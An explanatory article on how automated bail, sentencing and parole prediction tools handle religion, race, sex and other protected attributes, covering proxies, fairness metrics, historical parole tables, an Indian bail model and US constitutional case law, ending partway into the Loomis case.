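# Religion and other protected attributes in automated bail and sentencing prediction

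## What do bail and sentencing predictions measure, and what is a protected attribute?

Bail and sentencing prediction uses statistical models to estimate how a criminal defendant will behave or how a judge will rule, both when a court decides whether to hold the defendant before trial and when it chooses a punishment after a conviction. Courts in the United States, the United Kingdom and Malaysia use such models, and researchers in India have built them from published judgments. The models raise the questions of whether they may lawfully take into account personal characteristics such as religion, race and sex, and whether leaving these out changes much. Most of the measurement so far concerns race in the United States, and far less concerns religion.

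### Where a prediction enters a criminal case

After an arrest, a court decides whether the accused waits for trial at home or in jail. Section 2 of India's code of criminal procedure, the Bharatiya Nagarik Suraksha Sanhita, 2023, defines bail as release from custody on conditions that an officer or court imposes, once the accused signs a bond. A bond is a promise to return to court, often backed by money. If the court refuses bail, the accused stays in pretrial detention without having been convicted of the offence charged. *IBPS* (Srivastava, Raj and colleagues, 2025), a paper on predicting Indian bail rulings, reports that such prisoners, known in India as undertrials, made up more than 75% of the country's prison population in December 2022.

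US federal law treats the bail decision largely as a forecast. Under the United States Code's *Release and Detention Pending Judicial Proceedings* (2024), a judge must release the defendant on a promise or an unsecured bond unless that would fail to secure their return to court or would endanger someone. In that case, the judge imposes the least restrictive conditions that would be enough, such as a curfew or regular reporting to an agency, and orders detention only if no conditions would be enough. The judge weighs the charge, the evidence and the defendant's history, including family ties, employment, length of residence and criminal record. Indian law puts more weight on the accusation itself. For offences without an automatic right to bail, Section 480 of the Sanhita generally bars lower courts from releasing someone if there are reasonable grounds to believe them guilty of one of the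 gravest crimes, including those punishable with death.

At sentencing, the judge chooses a punishment within legal limits, and future conduct is only one consideration. Retribution and deterrence ordinarily count too, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) point out in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on prediction in criminal courts. Courts use a forecast when they want to know who could safely serve a sentence outside prison. Virginia introduced a tool for this purpose in 2003 to send fewer low-risk offenders to prison. Parole boards face a similar question when they consider releasing a prisoner early.

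An archived survey in *AI and Human Rights*, by the US privacy organisation EPIC, found that such tools existed in almost every US state by 2019–20, many of them for pretrial decisions. The tools advise judges, who still make the decisions. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the first randomised field trial of such a tool. Judges followed its recommendations about 70% of the time, and their error rates on reoffending did not differ significantly from those of judges who worked without it.

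### The defendant's conduct or the judge's ruling

Prediction in bail and sentencing can mean two things. A risk tool is a checklist or model that scores how likely a defendant is to miss court, be rearrested or reoffend. Judgment prediction forecasts what a judge will decide, usually from the text of the case. An accurate forecast doesn't show that the judge's decision was right.

A model that predicts judges' decisions can rank defendants differently from one that predicts defendants' conduct. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2018 study of New York bail decisions by the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, in which judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk almost as often as defendants with a 48% risk. A model trained on those judges' decisions would give the two groups similar chances of release, while a model trained on the defendants' conduct would rate the first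 group as much riskier.

A model trained on past rulings also learns any bias in them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that judges in one district refuse bail to 60 of every 100 Muslim applicants and to 40 of every 100 Hindu applicants whose cases are otherwise alike. If the case files give a model some way to tell the groups apart, it will predict these rulings more accurately by forecasting more refusals for Muslims. Global Voices' *When the judge meets the algorithm* (2025) reports, but does not measure, the concern that training data from Indian case law may contain patterns of discrimination by caste, gender, class or religion.

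Judges also differ from one another, which makes rulings a less stable target for prediction. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 22,361 bail cases that 21 magistrates decided in Harris County, Texas. In similar cases, a magistrate's ruling matched their own earlier rulings 76% of the time, but two different magistrates agreed only about 55% of the time. One pair disagreed in 94% of cases involving people aged 24 or younger. A model trained on rulings from many judges learns a blend of their habits, which may not match how any one judge rules.

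Such a blend can return to court as a sentencing recommendation. The Blavatnik School of Government's *AI in Malaysian Criminal Justice* (2026) describes a system that Malaysian judges can consult for a recommended range of sentences, based on patterns in earlier cases from the states of Sabah and Sarawak. The recommendation is not binding. MalaysiaNow (2022) reported an analysis that found judges in the two states followed it in a third of the cases.

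Risk tools depend on the police rather than on past rulings. Nobody observes offending directly, so developers train on rearrest, reconviction or reimprisonment. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020) uses the term "target variable bias" for cases where the gap between offending and the recorded outcome differs by race. If police stop one group more often for drugs, a member of that group who behaves exactly like everyone else will still have a higher chance of rearrest, and a model will predict that chance correctly. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) argue in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* that if the measure of error is itself biased, a model's error rate is a poor guide to how much is lost by making it fairer.

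The direction of racial bias in arrest data can vary by offence. In *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021) accept that racial minorities in the US face a higher risk of arrest for drug and traffic offences, but they found a different pattern in about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 states recorded between 2007 and 2016. Police arrested Black and White offenders at similar rates for murder and rape. For assault and robbery, police generally arrested White offenders more often, largely because arrest rates were lower in places with a larger share of Black offenders. A developer therefore cannot assume which way arrest data are biased, and would need to measure any religious bias separately.

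Missed court dates are a cleaner target, since they depend less on where police patrol. But every outcome at the bail stage is subject to what Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the selective label problem. Outcomes are recorded only for released defendants, so no one knows what jailed defendants would have done. If judges detain members of one religious group more readily, the members they release are a more select group, and a model trained on their records may predict poorly for the rest.

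### Checklists, statistical models and language models

The simplest kind of system is a points checklist. A common American one is the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), whose results anyone with the form could check by hand. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR) supports courts that use the tool. According to APPR's *How the PSA Works*, the PSA uses nine factors to estimate the chance of three outcomes: a missed court date, a new arrest and a new violent arrest. Staff usually look up the factors in local databases. Each factor earns points according to how strongly it relates to an outcome. APPR's *Pretrial Readiness* explains how the totals become two scores from 1 to 6, plus a warning flag for violence. A locally written matrix then links the scores to release conditions.

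A statistical model on structured data also starts from recorded fields such as age, charge and earlier convictions, but a computer works out how to combine them. It may fit a weight for each field, or build decision trees, which sort cases through a series of yes-or-no questions. The distinction from a checklist is not sharp, because the PSA's own weights seem to come from a regression whose results its developers rounded to whole numbers. Newer machine-learning methods are rarely used outside research, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one deployed example, at Pennsylvania's parole board. Structured data can be used to predict either target. Manchanda and colleagues used it to model rulings, and found that for 17 of the 21 magistrates, trees at most five questions deep reproduced at least 85% of the decisions. This slightly overstates how well the trees performed, because the researchers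 had first set aside the cases that no good tree could explain, between 2% and 33% for each magistrate. Magistrates also refused release on a personal bond in 82.5% of all cases, so a rule that always predicted refusal would often have been right.

The third kind is a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, which takes the narrative of a case as input. Srivastava and colleagues built theirs from 150,430 bail judgments of five Indian High Courts. They used one language model to extract the facts, arguments, statutes and outcome of each case, then trained a model to predict whether the court would grant bail and to write out reasons. The model was right 47% of the time without this training, 65% after training on the cases, and 79% when the training also included the text of the relevant statutes. Courts in the dataset granted roughly three-quarters of ordinary applications,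 so on cases in the same proportions, a program that always answered "granted" would be nearly as accurate as the best version.

Models that use the text of written judgments rely on the facts as a judge set them down when explaining a decision. *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026) argues that standard research treats these accounts as neutral when they often lean towards guilt, so models learn the prosecution's view of the case. The text can also contain names, places of worship, festivals and neighbourhoods that the designers did not choose as inputs.

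### Protected attributes, proxies and blinding

A protected attribute is a personal characteristic, such as religion, race, caste or sex, on which the law restricts unequal treatment. Both the list of attributes and the strictness of the restriction vary between countries. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (Berk, Heidari and colleagues, 2017) describes a model that predicts an outcome *Y* from legitimate predictors *L*, such as earlier convictions, and possibly from protected predictors *S*, such as race or gender.

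*L* and *S* are rarely independent. A proxy is a permitted input that carries information about a protected attribute. A surname may indicate religion, and so may a district where religious communities live apart. Proxy inference means working out the attribute from such inputs. It requires no intent, because if religion helps to predict the outcome and names help to predict religion, ordinary training will tend to put weight on names. Berk and colleagues observe that even a criminal record can carry forward earlier unjust treatment.

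Blinding means removing the protected attribute from a model's inputs and keeping the others. MalaysiaNow reports that the maker of the Malaysian sentencing system did this by removing the "race" variable in response to concerns about bias. Officials using the version for Peninsular Malaysia still enter the offender's nationality, among other details. British tools for predicting rearrest also omit race. Their defenders call them objective because two people of the same age and gender with the same arrest record get the same score. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) notes that this defence relies on arrest being a good stand-in for offending.

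It helps to ask *when* a system uses an attribute, because the answer can differ at each stage:

- **Training.** The developer includes religion in the data from which the model learns its weights. Berk and colleagues allow protected attributes at this stage because they are associated with the outcome.
- **Scoring.** A clerk enters a particular defendant's religion, and the score may change as a result.
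- **Auditing.** Someone compares the finished scores across religious groups to see who bears the errors.

A developer can use religion to train a model but withhold it when the model scores defendants, or can keep it out of both steps and use it only in the audit. An auditor needs some information about religion, recorded or estimated, to compare religious groups.

### What an audit would compare

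The table shows an invented audit of 100 defendants in each of two religious groups. The court released all of them, so the auditor knows who later missed court. The tool labelled each person high or low risk.

| Invented figures | Group A | Group B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Labelled high risk, missed court | 36 | 12 |
| Labelled high risk, came to court | 24 | 8 |
| Labelled low risk, missed court | 4 | 8 |
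| Labelled low risk, came to court | 36 | 72 |
| **Base rate** (all who missed court) | 40% | 20% |
| **Share labelled high risk** | 60% | 20% |
| **Missed court, among those labelled high risk** | 60% | 60% |
| **Missed court, among those labelled low risk** | 10% | 10% |
| **False positive rate** | 24 of 60 = 40% | 8 of 80 = 10% |
| **False negative rate** | 4 of 40 = 10% | 8 of 20 = 40% |

The base rate is the share of a group for whom the predicted outcome occurs. Demographic parity requires each group to receive a given prediction at the same rate. This tool falls far short, with rates of 60% for one group and 20% for the other. Calibration requires people with the same score to have the same outcome rate in every group. The tool is calibrated because defendants labeled "high risk" have a 60% chance of missing court, whichever group they belong to.

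The false positive rate is the share labelled high risk among defendants who did not go on to miss court (or, for other tools, to offend). This rate is four times as high in group A as in group B. The false negative rate is the share labelled low risk among those who did miss court, and it is higher in group B. The long dispute over COMPAS, an American risk tool, centred on a similar conflict between calibration and equal error rates across racial groups. When base rates differ between groups, no imperfect tool can satisfy both.

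These figures also depend on the threshold the designer sets for high risk. Many models first produce a probability, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi say that whether 20% or 45% should count as high risk is a question of values, not fact. With a lower threshold, the model correctly flags more of the people who would miss court but also wrongly flags more of those who would attend.

The same arithmetic has a different meaning in judgment prediction, where the predicted outcome is "the judge refused bail" instead of "missed court". The base rates of 40% and 20% are now refusal rates, and a false positive is someone the judge released although the model predicted refusal. Calibration means that the forecasts match the rulings equally well in both groups, which would be just as true if the judges had refused group A twice as often out of prejudice.

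## Which personal attributes do existing tools use, and is religion among them?

None of the main bail and sentencing tools in the United States or England awards points for a defendant's religion. All of them use age, most use sex, and one uses citizenship. None lists race as an input, although some of the earliest parole tables counted it. Assessments have come closer to using religion in two cases. Illinois prison staff once judged a prisoner's childhood home partly on its religious training, and assessors today examine the ideology of people convicted of terrorism.

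### What today's tools score

The PSA is the easiest tool to check. Its nine factors are:

- age at the current arrest
- whether the current offence is violent
- whether another charge was pending at the time
- earlier misdemeanour convictions
- earlier felony convictions
- earlier violent convictions
- missed court dates in the past two years
- older missed court dates
- any earlier sentence to incarceration

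A one-page explainer, the Arnold Foundation's *The Public Safety Assessment (PSA)*, also lists eleven things the tool leaves out, including religion, race, gender, national origin and home address. Courts can't add any of these locally, because Advancing Pretrial's *Responsible Use of the Public Safety Assessment* (2022) requires them to score the tool using only the nine factors and the official definitions. This restriction applies only to the score, and the judge still sees the defendant and the rest of the file at the hearing.

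COMPAS is harder to check. R Street (2023), a US think tank, lists its input categories as criminal history, substance use, family, employment and education, and living situation, but notes that the company keeps the specifics secret. NAPSA, the American association of pretrial services agencies, quotes researchers who complained that the owner "refuses to share the factors, weights, scaling, and detailed validations". None of the known categories suggests that COMPAS uses religion, and a direct question about it would be hard to hide because defendants answer part of the questionnaire themselves. However, nobody outside the company can see how much each answer counts. COMPAS does take sex into account, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted in the Loomis case in 2016.

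US pretrial officers use the federal Pretrial Risk Assessment to estimate whether a defendant will miss court or be arrested again. It scores age and citizenship along with criminal history, education, employment, housing and drug use. Citizenship would carry some information about religion in a district where most non-citizens share a faith. After sentencing, the federal Bureau of Prisons uses another tool, PATTERN, to help decide which prisoners can earn an earlier move out of prison. PATTERN has separate scales for men and women, so two prisoners with the same record can receive different scores because of their sex.

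In England and Wales, probation staff use the Offender Group Reconviction Scale (OGRS), which estimates the chance of reconviction from age, sex and criminal record. The Offender Assessment System (OASys) is longer and also covers housing, work, drugs, alcohol and attitudes, and produces its own risk scores.

The table shows which attributes count towards each score. It includes the original version of Virginia's sentencing tool.

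| Tool | Age | Sex | Race | Nationality | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSA | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| COMPAS | Yes | Yes | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| Federal pretrial tool | Yes | No | No | Citizenship | No |
| PATTERN | Yes | Separate scales | No | No | No |
| OGRS | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| OASys scores | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Virginia sentencing tool | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |

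A "no" means only that the attribute adds no points to the score. The agency may still record it elsewhere, and other inputs may correlate with it. Starr (2013), in *Evidence-Based Sentencing and the Scientific Rationalization of Discrimination*, objects to basing sentences on tools that include demographic and socioeconomic variables. Critics argue that marital history and employment are proxies for race and poverty. Designers usually defend the use of sex by saying it improves accuracy, because women tend to reoffend less than men with similar records.

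### Nationality and race in the early parole tables

Statistical prediction entered criminal justice through parole. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a study of 3,000 prisoners whom Illinois had paroled from three institutions. He used 21 factors to compare those who violated parole with those who did not. Stevenson and Cox (2026) report in *Eugenic Criminology and the Birth of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice* that these factors included race or nationality, "mental age", and social types such as "hobo" and "ne'er-do-well".

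*Prediction Methods and Parole* (Vold, 1931) explains how Burgess scored prisoners. Burgess took the average parole violation rate at each prison as his baseline, and gave a prisoner one point for every factor on which he belonged to a class with a lower rate. At Joliet prison, 28.4% of all parolees broke their parole, but only 12.2% of those with a regular work record did, so a regular work record earned a point. A prisoner also gained or missed a point for nationality, depending on whether earlier parolees of the same origin had broken parole less often than average, and that point counted as much as the one for his work record.

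Joliet parolees with higher totals broke parole far less often. Of the 68 men with 16 or more points, 1.5% had broken their parole, compared with 76% of the 25 men with two to four points. Burgess had built the table from these same men's records, so the figures probably overstate how well it would have predicted the conduct of new parolees.

Race also came in through geography. Burgess included a neighbourhood factor, and Stevenson and Cox cite private notes in which two of its nine categories were for Black neighbourhoods. In 1931, Burgess's former assistant Clark Tibbitts produced a table for young men at Pontiac, another Illinois institution, that gave "white marks" for favourable factors and "black marks" for unfavourable ones. The unfavourable factors included being Black and coming from or returning to a Black community. A Black prisoner from such a community was therefore marked down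 more than once for closely related facts.

Neither Vold nor Stevenson and Cox list religious observance among the factors they attribute to Burgess. But religion and nationality were not always kept separate, and a religious minority could end up in a classification by national origin. An unpublished 1930 memorandum by Tibbitts and the sociologist William Ogburn is an example, though it was not a parole score. It sorted people in Chicago's organised crime by origin, treated Jews as a group comparable to the Italians and the Irish, and reported that the three groups together made up 80% of the owners and managers of crime syndicates.

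Not every early researcher used race. Vold's own study covered 1,192 men on parole in Minnesota and recorded their state or country of birth, but not their race or religion. It also included moral judgments, such as whether a man seemed honest and whether he had a record of "sexual immorality". The evidence that race predicted anything was also mixed. Vold describes a 1921 study of 143 boys from the Whittier reform school that found little or no relation between their conduct under supervision and their race, age, home conditions or any of the several other factors it examined.

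### Why designers dropped race

Illinois first dropped race from its parole predictions for statistical reasons. The state had used parole prediction routinely since 1933, and the sociologist Lloyd Ohlin described a revised version in his manual *Selection for Parole* (Russell Sage Foundation, 1951). Ohlin tested 27 factors and kept 12, and "Nationality and racial origin" was among those that failed. That factor had four classes based on where a prisoner's parents were born, plus one for "Negro" and one for "white or other".

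Race may still have been related to parole outcomes even though it failed Ohlin's tests. Ohlin excluded factors that were weakly associated with the outcome, unreliable, unstable over time, or heavily overlapping with a better factor. The same tests removed age and the detailed criminal record, both of which are central to modern tools. The revised table still sorted prisoners into types such as "first" and "habitual" offender, so it kept much of the information in the criminal record. The remaining factors may also have carried some of the information in race.

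One likely route for bias was a factor called "social type", which had more usable classes than any other. Violation rates ranged from zero for an "erring citizen" to 48% for a "drug addict". Staff were to choose the type that reflected how "conventional society" did or would regard the offender, which left room for society's prejudices about race or religion. When Ohlin had a sample classified again a year later, the two classifications agreed in 83% of cases, the lowest figure for any of the 12 factors. Even high agreement would not have ruled out bias, since staff can share a prejudice.

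Religion was not one of the 27 factors, but it was part of the definition of "home status", a factor Ohlin kept that described the prisoner's early family life. A "superior" home had no serious money problems or apparent discord, and showed "some evidence of religious and moral training". The parents were often active in church, social or civic affairs. A religious upbringing may therefore have helped some prisoners' scores, although the definition did not favour a named denomination. Churches were the only places of worship it mentioned, so staff had to decide how to treat a family that attended a synagogue.

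Burgess and the criminologist Thorsten Sellin, who wrote the manual's introduction, wanted to add ratings from prison staff, possibly including chaplains, but only if the ratings proved to correlate with conduct on parole. A chaplain's rating might well have reflected whether the prisoner attended services.

Prediction tools spread slowly after that. According to *History, Race, and Prediction*, California and the federal government adopted them in the 1970s, and 26 other states had followed by 2004. Over the same period, the tools generally used fewer factors and relied more on criminal history. This left less room for social judgments like those in the Illinois table, but arrests and convictions can reflect unequal policing.

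Virginia left race out of its sentencing tool for a different reason. By published accounts, the tool's designers found that race predicted reoffending, but excluded it because they thought it stood in for social disadvantages they had not measured, such as poor schooling and a lack of job opportunities. The tool did score age, sex, employment and marital status. If the designers were right about race, employment recorded part of the same disadvantage, so removing race cannot have removed all of its influence.

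Ohlin's tests implied that Illinois lost little accuracy by leaving race out, whereas Virginia's designers gave up a predictor they believed worked. The Arnold Foundation later advertised the absence of race and gender as a benefit of the PSA, describing the tool's information as "race- and gender-neutral". That phrase describes only the inputs, and the scores could still be less accurate or harsher for some groups.

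None of these sources describes anyone testing a defendant's religion as a predictor and then rejecting it, as Virginia did with race. Religion's absence from modern tools is therefore weak evidence about whether it would predict anything.

### Neighbourhood labels and extremist ideology

Police in Durham, in north-east England, brought ethnic labels into a prediction model through data they bought. Their Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) forecast whether an arrested person would reoffend, to help officers decide whom to offer a rehabilitation programme instead of prosecution. Most of its inputs concerned criminal history, but one was a category from Mosaic, a commercial product that sorts households into lifestyle groups for marketing. Campaigners who looked at the categories said some had ethnic labels, such as "Asian Heritage". Durham later removed Mosaic from the model.

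Such a label describes an area or household type and may be wrong about the person. A white Christian tenant, for example, could receive it because of the neighbours. It is even less reliable as a guide to religion than to ethnicity, because British Asians include Muslims, Hindus, Sikhs and Christians. Even so, a model that used it could give people different predictions depending on the ethnic make-up of their street, even if the police never entered their ethnicity.

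Guides for assessing extremism come closer to considering religion. In England and Wales, prison and probation staff use the Extremism Risk Guidance (ERG22+) with people convicted of terrorism offences. Its 22 factors cover a person's engagement with an extremist group or cause, their intent to do harm and their capability to do it. Another guide, VERA-2R, includes commitment to an ideology that justifies violence. With both guides, a trained assessor considers the factors and reaches a judgment, rather than adding up points to get a score as in the PSA.

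Both guides apply to far-right ideology as well as to violent jihadism, so being Muslim is not in itself a risk factor. But when the ideology is religious, the assessor has the difficult task of separating beliefs that support violence from the rest of a person's faith, and may have little to go on except what the person says and does in prison. Assessors might disagree, for example, about whether more frequent prayer shows ordinary piety or deepening commitment to the cause. These guides are for a small group of offenders, and the concern does not apply to tools with no questions about belief.

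### The Indian Bail Prediction System

The bail model that Srivastava and colleagues built, known as the Indian Bail Prediction System, has no field for religion or caste. Its dataset has 13 structured variables:

- **The application:** case number, bail type, outcome and whether the applicant withdrew
- **The accused:** age, health and criminal history
- **The case:** statutes, facts and a crime category derived from them
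- **Timing and length:** arrest date, judgment date and the length of the judgment

Sex is not on the list either. Many of the fields are empty, and only 34.2% of the records have a valid age. Among those, courts granted bail to 84.1% of applicants aged 65 or over and 67.7% of those aged 18 to 30. These rates are not adjusted for charges or criminal history, which may explain part of the gap.

Besides the short fields, the model uses the details of the incident and the arguments for and against bail, which a language model extracts from each judgment using a template. The incident details average about three sentences per case. The template has no field for anyone's religion, but the language model's instructions do not exclude names or references to religion. The extracted text includes these details only if the judge wrote them and the language model kept them.

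Even the list of statutes in a case can reveal a protected attribute. India's Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes (Prevention of Atrocities) Act punishes certain acts against members of historically oppressed castes and tribes by people outside those groups. A model can therefore infer something about the caste of both the accused and the alleged victim from a charge under the Act. Courts granted bail in fewer than 20% of the cases that cited Section 18, which restricts bail sought before arrest. A model can learn to predict refusal in these cases by following that legal rule, without learning any prejudice about caste. A charge under a state law on religious conversion could similarly hint at religion.

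The system's best accuracy, 79%, covers all applicants together. Srivastava and colleagues report no results by religion or caste, so the system could be less accurate for one religious group without this appearing in the published figures. They warn that granted applications greatly outnumber the other outcomes, which may lead the model to perform worse on the rarer ones. If courts refused one religious group more often, a model that was weak at recognising refusals would make more mistakes about that group, even if it had no information about religion.

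The expert-checked test set is also too small for a good comparison. Three legal experts annotated 100 cases, which Srivastava and colleagues chose to balance the five courts and the three types of application. If 14 of the 100 applicants were Muslim (an invented figure), one more error would lower the accuracy for Muslims by about seven percentage points. The full dataset is large enough for a much more precise test, but someone would first have to determine the applicants' religion.

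## Does United States law allow religion, race or sex in a risk score?

No American court appears to have ruled on a risk tool that gives points for religion, because none of the main tools does so. Under existing case law, courts would almost certainly strike down an item that raised a defendant's score for being Muslim, Catholic or Black, though they would almost certainly uphold one based on age. It is less clear whether a tool may use sex. The best-known ruling, from Wisconsin in 2016, accepted a tool that did, but the defendant hadn't raised the strongest constitutional objection. The law protects defendants least against proxies for these attributes. A defendant who challenges a neutral-looking item, such as a home address, usually has to prove that someone chose it to disadvantage a group.

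### How a court would review a single item

The Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution requires states to give everyone "the equal protection of the laws", and courts hold the federal government to much the same standard under the Fifth. The duty applies to public bodies, including a county court that uses a private company's software. If a rule openly sorts people by some characteristic, judges ask how important the government's aim is and how closely the sorting fits it. They apply a stricter test to some characteristics than to others. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?*, cite a 1988 Supreme Court decision, *Clark v. Jeter*, for the usual three levels of scrutiny.

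If a hypothetical pretrial tool added two points for belonging to a particular religion, one for being male and two for being under 23, a court would review each item separately.

| Item | Level of review | Aim must be | Fit must be | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religion (or race) | Strict scrutiny | Compelling | The least restrictive means | Struck down |
| Sex | Intermediate scrutiny | Important | Substantially related to the aim | Unsettled |
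| Age | Rational basis | Legitimate | Rationally connected to the aim | Upheld |

The Supreme Court listed religion with race and alienage (not being a citizen) as suspect grounds in *New Orleans v. Dukes* (1976), though it has decided most religion cases under the First Amendment. The religion item's aim would probably pass, since the Court called preventing crime by people under arrest a compelling interest in *United States v. Salerno* (1987), but its fit to that aim would not. Suppose 12% of the religion's members miss court, compared with 10% of everyone else (invented figures). The item reflects a real difference, yet 88 of every 100 members would get the extra points and then come to court as ordered. The county could instead score each person's own missed court dates or send everyone a text reminder, neither of which requires knowing anyone's religion.

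The nearest precedent for using sex in a risk score is *Craig v. Boren* (1976), in which the Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that let women buy weak beer at 18 but made men wait until 21. Oklahoma defended the law with figures showing that police had arrested 2% of men aged 18 to 20 for drunk driving, compared with 0.18% of women. The rate for men was more than ten times higher, but that did not save the law, because 98% of the men had not been arrested. Lawyers defending a risk tool could argue that reoffending is much more common than drunk driving, and that the tool combines sex with a criminal record instead of relying on sex alone. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether those arguments would be enough.

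Age is easier to justify in a risk score than religion, race or sex. Younger defendants are more likely to be rearrested, and under rational basis review, which courts apply to age classifications, a plausible connection like this is enough. In 1976 the Supreme Court upheld a Massachusetts law that required state police officers to retire at 50, even if they were still fit for the job.

Nguyen and colleagues point out that the Supreme Court reviews a state's discrimination against non-citizens strictly but gives the federal government more leeway. The citizenship item in the federal pretrial tool is therefore easier to defend legally than the same item would be in a state tool. Nguyen and colleagues also infer a consensus against using national origin, because they found no literature on tools that use it or citizenship. The federal tool does use citizenship, which counts against that inference,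 at least for citizenship.

### Why religion is a special case

The First Amendment gives religion protection that race and sex lack. Its free exercise clause covers belief and practice, and in *Church of the Lukumi Babalu Aye v. Hialeah* (1993) the Supreme Court used it to strike down city ordinances aimed at animal sacrifice in the Santería religion. The establishment clause forbids the government from preferring one denomination over another. In 2025 the Court unanimously enforced that rule in favor of a Catholic charity that Wisconsin had denied a tax exemption.

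The two clauses together rule out rewards as well as penalties. A county could not add two points to a Muslim's score or take two points off a Baptist's. Taking points off for anyone who worships weekly would treat the faiths more evenly but would still favour believers over non-believers. It would also pressure defendants to start worshipping to get out of jail, which a race item would not do because defendants cannot change their race.

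In *Zant v. Stephens* (1983), a death penalty case, the U.S. Supreme Court wrote that due process would have required a court to set the sentence aside if Georgia had used a factor that was "constitutionally impermissible or totally irrelevant to the sentencing process", such as race, religion or political affiliation. Courts quote this remark more than any other on religion at sentencing. The jury had relied on several aggravating circumstances, and Georgia's supreme court later threw out one of them as too vague. The justices distinguished that vague factor from the impermissible ones and let the death sentence stand. Because Georgia had not used an impermissible factor, the remark was not strictly necessary to the decision, but lower courts treat it as settled law.

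Courts have also extended this rule to the judge's religion. Jim Bakker, a television preacher, received 45 years in prison and a $500,000 fine for defrauding his followers. At sentencing, the judge complained that "those of us who do have a religion are ridiculed as being saps". In *United States of America v. James O. Bakker* (1991), the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, vacated the sentence and sent the case to a different judge. It accepted that judges may voice a community's outrage, but said they may not punish a defendant for offending their own faith.

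The Eleventh Circuit, another federal appeals court, ruled the same way in *United States of America v. Yvonne Wiley Hall* (2017). Hall had committed bank fraud while under supervision for an earlier fraud. The guidelines suggested 21 to 27 months. The judge asked whether she had ever picked up a Bible, told her she had turned herself into a demon, and sentenced her to 36 months. The appeals court vacated the sentence even though her lawyer's failure to object at the time had made the appeal much harder to win.

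In both cases the appeals judges had to infer from a few spoken remarks whether religion had affected the punishment. They would not have to infer this from a scoring form that counted religion, because the form would list the points for it.

### Belief, conduct and the crime itself

United States law allows the use of some facts connected with religion. The leading case on beliefs is *Dawson v. Delaware*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1992. Prosecutors had told a Delaware jury that David Dawson, a white man who had murdered a white woman after escaping from prison, belonged to the Aryan Brotherhood, which the First Amendment Encyclopedia's entry on the case describes as a prison gang with racist beliefs. The Court ruled that this violated his First Amendment rights because the evidence proved only that he held abstract beliefs. The agreed statement that the jury heard did not describe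 what the gang's Delaware branch believed, and racism had nothing to do with the murder.

However, the justices refused to ban such evidence altogether. They suggested that membership of a group that endorses killing might help a jury decide whether a defendant would be dangerous in future. This reasoning would presumably apply to a religious group as well as a racist one. If an American court used one of the extremism guides at sentencing, an assessor could probably rely on a defendant's commitment to a doctrine of violence, but not on membership of the wider faith from which the doctrine came.

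Religion may also be part of the crime. In 2008 three masked men robbed a Sunday service at a Presbyterian church in North Carolina. The judge told them they had taken "God's money" and gave each of them ten consecutive terms of 64 to 86 months, or at least 53 years in all. The Fourth Circuit, which had ruled for Bakker, refused to intervene in *Deyton v. Keller* (2012). It reasoned that a judge must ignore religion as a characteristic of the criminal but may consider it as a characteristic of the crime, and that the robbery would have been equally shocking in a mosque or synagogue. The ruling offers only limited support for considering religion, because federal judges who review state sentences at that late stage must defer heavily to the state courts. It also rests on the harm to the congregation, which is a reason for heavier punishment but little evidence of whether the robbers would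 offend again, so it does not justify adding a point to a risk score.

It is less clear whether a risk score may count a defendant's own worship. In *Kerr v. Farrey* (1996), a federal appeals court ruled for a Wisconsin prisoner who had to attend Narcotics Anonymous meetings with strong religious content. If he stayed away, he faced a higher security rating and a note in his file that could hurt his chances of parole. The prison could require drug treatment, but not a religious programme. By the same reasoning, a risk tool could count completed treatment programmes if prisoners could choose a secular one.

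The problem is less severe for bail judges, because federal law requires them to consider a defendant's ties to the community, which can include religious ties. If a rabbi promises to drive a defendant to court, the promise is evidence that the defendant will appear. The same promise from a football coach would be equally good evidence, and a judge who treats the two alike is weighing the promise rather than religion.

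### *Buck v. Davis*: race as evidence of future danger

The closest the Supreme Court has come to ruling on a risk score is a case about a psychologist's testimony. Duane Buck murdered his former girlfriend and another man in Texas in 1995, and the jury could sentence him to death only if it thought he was likely to be violent again. His own lawyer called the psychologist, Walter Quijano. According to a summary by the UNC School of Government (2017), Quijano testified that Buck probably would not be violent, but named race as one of the relevant factors and said Buck was statistically more likely to commit violent acts because he is Black. After hearing this testimony, the jury sentenced Buck to death.

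Six justices ruled for Buck, according to Howe's *Opinion analysis* (2017), a report on the legal news site SCOTUSblog. Although Quijano had mentioned race only twice, Chief Justice John Roberts said that "some toxins can be deadly in small doses". The same reasoning would apply to a developer's argument that race or religion carried only a small weight among many factors.

Buck won on the narrow ground that his lawyer had acted incompetently by calling Quijano, which breached his right to effective counsel. The Court did not apply strict scrutiny to a statistical model, and it had no reason to discuss proxies. But Roberts added that a state plainly could not argue that a defendant's race made him dangerous, and he cited the passage in *Zant* that lists religion next to race. Justice Clarence Thomas, dissenting, thought the facts so unusual that the ruling would have little effect on other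 cases.

### *State v. Loomis*: sex in COMPAS

Prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, and COMPAS rated him a high risk on all three of its scales. The judge cited the rating when ruling out probation. Loomis appealed, arguing among other things that due process entitled him to a sentence that took no account of his sex.

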